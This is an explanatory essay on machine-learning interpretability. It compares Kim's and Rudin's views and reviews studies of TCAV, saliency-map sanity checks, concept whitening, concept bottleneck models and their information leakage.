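They then compared the activations for images of seven concepts in ResNet18. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Whitening removes correlations by design, so some improvement was inevitable. A more informative comparison is with a third network, which Chen and colleagues trained to recognise the same concepts in the same layer but without whitening. Its ratio was still 0.85, so teaching a network to recognise concepts is evidently not enough to separate them.

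They also tested, on 14 concepts, how well each method ranked images of a concept above other images. The whitened axes generally did better than TCAV's vectors. To measure how much a concept matters, they shuffled the values on its axis and divided the network's new error by its original error. Unlike a TCAV score, this ratio reflects the size of the effect. "Airplane" mattered much more for recognising an airfield than unrelated concepts did.

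But a concept's axis does not always represent the concept it is named after. In the second layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against blue backgrounds. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the limited complexity of early layers. They also conceded that removing all correlation between concepts may be too strict, since some, such as "airplane" and "sky", are naturally correlated.

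Rudin and her coauthors classed concept whitening as inherently interpretable while admitting that it does not fully explain the network's computations. That label seems generous, because a person still cannot follow how the later layers reach an answer. The method does weaken Kim's argument about effort, because an owner who can retrain a network may need only one more pass through the data. It does not help someone who cannot change the model.

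### Where Kim and Rudin agree

In her 2021 lecture slides, *Interpretability*, Kim quoted Rudin's sentence about the myth of a trade-off and answered "True that". She listed supporting papers, including several of Rudin's and Kim's own *Mind the Gap*. In the same year, Kim and Doshi-Velez cited Rudin when they wrote that "one can argue" that interpretable models are the "moral gold standard" for accountability, especially in high-stakes situations. They did not say that developers must always use them.

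Kim also warned her audience that approximate explanations will sometimes be wrong. But she cautioned against assuming that every decision tree is interpretable, and showed one with 23 numbered nodes whose overall logic is hard to see. Rudin would not disagree, since she criticised older algorithms for producing models with 200 conditions when five might do.

Rudin accepted that explanations can expose faults. She described a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. She wrote that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. This is the same kind of check as Kim's test for "blue".

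### Is a partial explanation good enough?

Kim and Rudin still differ over high-stakes uses such as medicine. In her slides, Kim described interpretability as "knowing enough for your goals" and wrote that for high-stakes applications she would rather have a "useful, well-validated explanation than nothing at all". She was responding to the view that explanations are meaningless without causality, so she was comparing an explanation with having none, whereas Rudin compares post hoc explanations with interpretable models.

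Rudin has the better argument where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In that case, Kim's remaining reasons are the cost and difficulty of replacing the old model, but Rudin argued that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more than the extra work. Where no such model exists, even Rudin's stricter rule would allow the black box, and a partial explanation may be the best that doctors can get, though it may not be well validated. In Rahman and colleagues' test, TCAV missed the right skin feature often enough that a hospital should not use it to certify that a network is safe. An unexpected score could still be a good reason to investigate.

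Rudin has since strengthened her argument about accuracy. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that she and her collaborators had proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. For example, if people with identical records have a 30% chance of defaulting on a loan, no model that uses only those records can be right more than 70% of the time on average, and a simple rule can match that. The argument is strongest for predictions about the future, such as loan defaults and arrests. It is weaker for many of the tasks on which Kim tested TCAV, such as recognizing zebras in photographs, because the correct answer is rarely in doubt.

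Rudin's recent work on breast cancer combines the two approaches. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her keynote at a conference of the operations research society, her team studied a black box that predicts cancer risk from mammograms years in advance. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, which performed nearly as well. Rudin's team therefore examined a trained black box, as Kim recommends, but used what they learned to build a replacement. Rudin's proposed ban might not cover this black box, because it applies only when the simpler model performs equally well.

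Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine when mistakes matter little, or when a person can check and correct the output, as with outlines of organs in medical images. She also said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers do not know what interpretability means for such models. People who want to understand a language model therefore cannot yet choose an interpretable one instead, which is the situation Kim described at Google in 2019.

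## Since 2018: tests of post hoc methods and concepts built into models

Kim had argued for explaining finished models, but from 2018 she co-authored several papers that tested post hoc methods, including her own, and reported failures. In 2020 she also returned to designing interpretable models, with a type of network that must predict named concepts before it gives its answer.

### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

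Researchers had often chosen between saliency methods by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed the danger of this by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp changes in an image without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's pictures. A map that traces a bird may therefore show only the bird's outline and nothing about the classifier.

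Adebayo, Kim and their co-authors proposed two tests:

1. Replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compare each new map with the original.
2. Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If a method's maps hardly change, they cannot help anyone find out what the network learned. The main results were:

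| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | From the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
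| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, then multiplied by the difference between the two images | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately. The bird remained visible because each pixel's gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value. For example, four pixels of a handwritten digit might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, where 0 is the black background. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 0.5 and 1, the map is 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.8. With random gradients of −3, 2, −0.6 and 0.9, it is 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.72. Both maps are blank on the background and marked on the digit, so they look alike unless the viewer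 notices the signs.

A method can pass the tests and still misdescribe the network, since passing only shows that its maps change with the weights. Whether a method fails may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests on these pictures, so its maps do depend on the network in some settings. That offers little reassurance to someone using it on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed as researchers randomized the network's weights.

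Other post hoc methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that several of them produced plausible explanations for random networks. These methods include classifiers that, like TCAV's, look for a property in a network's activations. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) Rahman and colleagues' network with shuffled melanoma labels looks like another case, since TCAV still found large effects for it.

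### Faults that nobody suspects

Kim had said that the purpose of interpretability was to find faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc methods reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal when the user does not know what to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. In the paper's example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

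The researchers, again including Kim, built networks with known faults. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check that a network relied on this added signal, they put it on images that the network had placed in other classes and measured how many the network then reassigned to the affected class. They called a network faulty if it reassigned more than 85% and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10%. They then tested TCAV, four kinds of saliency map, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction.

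The saliency maps did mark the tag when it was in the image. Compared with a map that marked only the tag, maps from faulty networks scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for similarity, where 1 means identical. But maps from sound networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so a marked tag was poor evidence that the network was using it.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, it detected the first two but struggled with the blur. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical signs, they found no significant difference between the scores for faulty and sound networks.

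They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew about the possible spurious signals and others did not. The median answers, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), were:

| Explanation | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told |
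|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency map) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. They also rated the sound network only 3, so some of that rejection may have been general wariness. SmoothGrad, which Kim had helped to develop, did not lead people to reject the faulty network even when they knew about the signals.

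This partly supports Kim's example of the doctor who tests a cancer classifier for "blue", since TCAV can expose a visible artefact that the doctor already suspects. But a doctor who tested only clinical signs could get similar scores from a faulty network and a sound one, and wrongly conclude that the faulty network was sound.

A doctor who suspects that a tag affects the network's answer can also test this more simply, by pasting the tag onto other images and seeing whether the answer changes. The researchers identified their faulty networks this way. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to add to an image, such as the shape of a gland.

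*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some post hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals. It introduces a score for comparing different types of explanation. But the evaluation uses explanations from both faulty and sound networks, whereas an engineer usually has one network and does not know whether it is faulty.

Kim also co-authored *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), about methods that divide credit for a prediction among the input's features. It covers methods that are "complete", meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference inputs. Suppose a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval, against an average of 20%. Income must get a credit of 50 points,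 whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's chance, lower it or make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general limit for complete methods that are also "linear", meaning that they treat features separately whenever the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties. For model classes as rich as neural networks, any test of local behaviour based on such credits satisfies specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where sensitivity is the rate of correct detections and specificity the rate of correct all-clears, so it can do no better than random guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case, but both methods also came close to random guessing in experiments on real data. The researchers recommend changing the feature and running the model again to see what happens. The theorem does not cover TCAV, whose scores do not add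 up to the model's output.

### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV looks for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them. In her 2021 lecture slides, Kim presented concept bottleneck models as the reverse of TCAV, with the concepts used to build a new model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which Kim co-authored, revived an idea from 2009 that had become less popular as ordinary neural networks grew more accurate.

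The model has two stages:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first stage, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a knee X-ray, and predicts concepts like "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". The second, *f*, uses only those predictions to produce the answer *ŷ*, in this case the severity of arthritis. To convert an ordinary network, developers resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and train each neuron to match its concept. They need concept labels for the training data, but not for new cases.

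Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the stages:

- **Independent:** train *g* to predict the concepts, and separately train *f* to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** train *g* first, then train *f* on *g*'s predictions, including the mistakes.
- **Joint:** train both together to minimise (error in the answer) + *λ* × (error in the concepts). A small *λ* puts the answer first.

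They used 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis, with 10 concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The bird errors are the share of photographs identified as the wrong species.

| Model | Knee error | Bird error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
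| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

For knees, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. For birds, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Koh and colleagues called this comparable, but it is a real loss of accuracy.

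Kim and her co-authors also trained linear classifiers to find the same concepts in the ordinary network, following the TCAV paper. These did worse than the bottleneck models, with an average concept error of 0.68 against 0.53 for knees, and 9% against 3% for birds. They concluded that if developers know which concepts practitioners would use, it helps to train the model on them instead of hoping to recover them later. They added that even a good linear classifier does not show how to change one concept inside an ordinary network and see whether the answer changes.

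A bottleneck model does allow this. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that concept and *f* recalculates the severity. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Users of iBCM could also correct a model through ideas they understood, but their edits changed the whole clustering, whereas the radiologist's correction affects only one case.

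The training method affects how well corrections work. The independent model had the lowest knee error once all ten concepts were correct, because its second stage had learned from true concepts. In a joint model with a very small *λ*, corrections slightly increased the error. All the corrections came from existing labels, so the tests simulated a user who never makes a mistake about a concept.

Concepts can also protect against some spurious signals. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. Several species share each concept, so the concepts were less tied to any one background.

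Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested how much these models help real users. Their 705 participants classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species, with a model that was right on eight items out of ten. For sparrows, people were 73% accurate without help, 79% when they saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could correct them. The differences between the last three figures were not significant. About a third of those who could correct concepts never did. The rest reached 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the answer, though they may simply have been more motivated. Correcting concepts brought no gain for emails, whose concepts were vaguer.

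These models are only partly interpretable by design. A person can see which concepts led to an answer, but the first stage is still a deep network, and nobody can follow how it detects a bone spur in an X-ray. In the knee X-ray model, the second stage was also a small neural network.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

Another objection is that the concept scores contain information beyond the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The study used post hoc methods, including saliency maps, to check a model that was supposed not to need them. Its evidence is therefore open to the doubts that Kim's own tests had raised.

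Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) presented stronger evidence in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true concept labels were always "no", so the second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

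The scores carried extra information because they were probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.1 for "is a 4" where a 0 scores 0.001. Both mean "no", but the second stage can use the difference to guess the digit. This happened even with sequential training, in which the first stage learns nothing about the final task. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in concept whitening. In a medical model, a score labelled "bone spurs" could carry information about something else, and a doctor who assumed it measured only bone spurs would misunderstand the prediction.

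One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such models as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a lot about the data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to training, which makes each concept's part of the network carry information about that concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. It proposes training each part to carry only information about its own concept.

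Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independent bottleneck model was 47.6% accurate, while a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%. Users could still correct the second model's concepts effectively, as long as training also penalised wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five activations with the most weight for each species were the same as in the independent model.

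This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful despite leakage. But a user still cannot tell from it what the 500 unnamed activations contribute to a particular answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model provides only a partial explanation of its answers and argues, much as Kim had, that partial explanations are still useful. Rudin's objection to incomplete explanations would then apply to a model with concepts built in.

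### New words and conversations

TCAV and concept bottleneck models start from concepts that people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models need new words for concepts they do not yet share. They accept that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but argue that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. Their method starts with a finished language model and trains only a representation for the new word.

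In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, propose learning about a trained language model by talking to it. In "agentic interpretability", the model builds up a picture of what the user understands and uses it to help the user understand the model, possibly including concepts that no person has yet. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals, as TCAV does.

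They acknowledge that the approach may give up completeness for interactivity, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. The approach is also hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the method.
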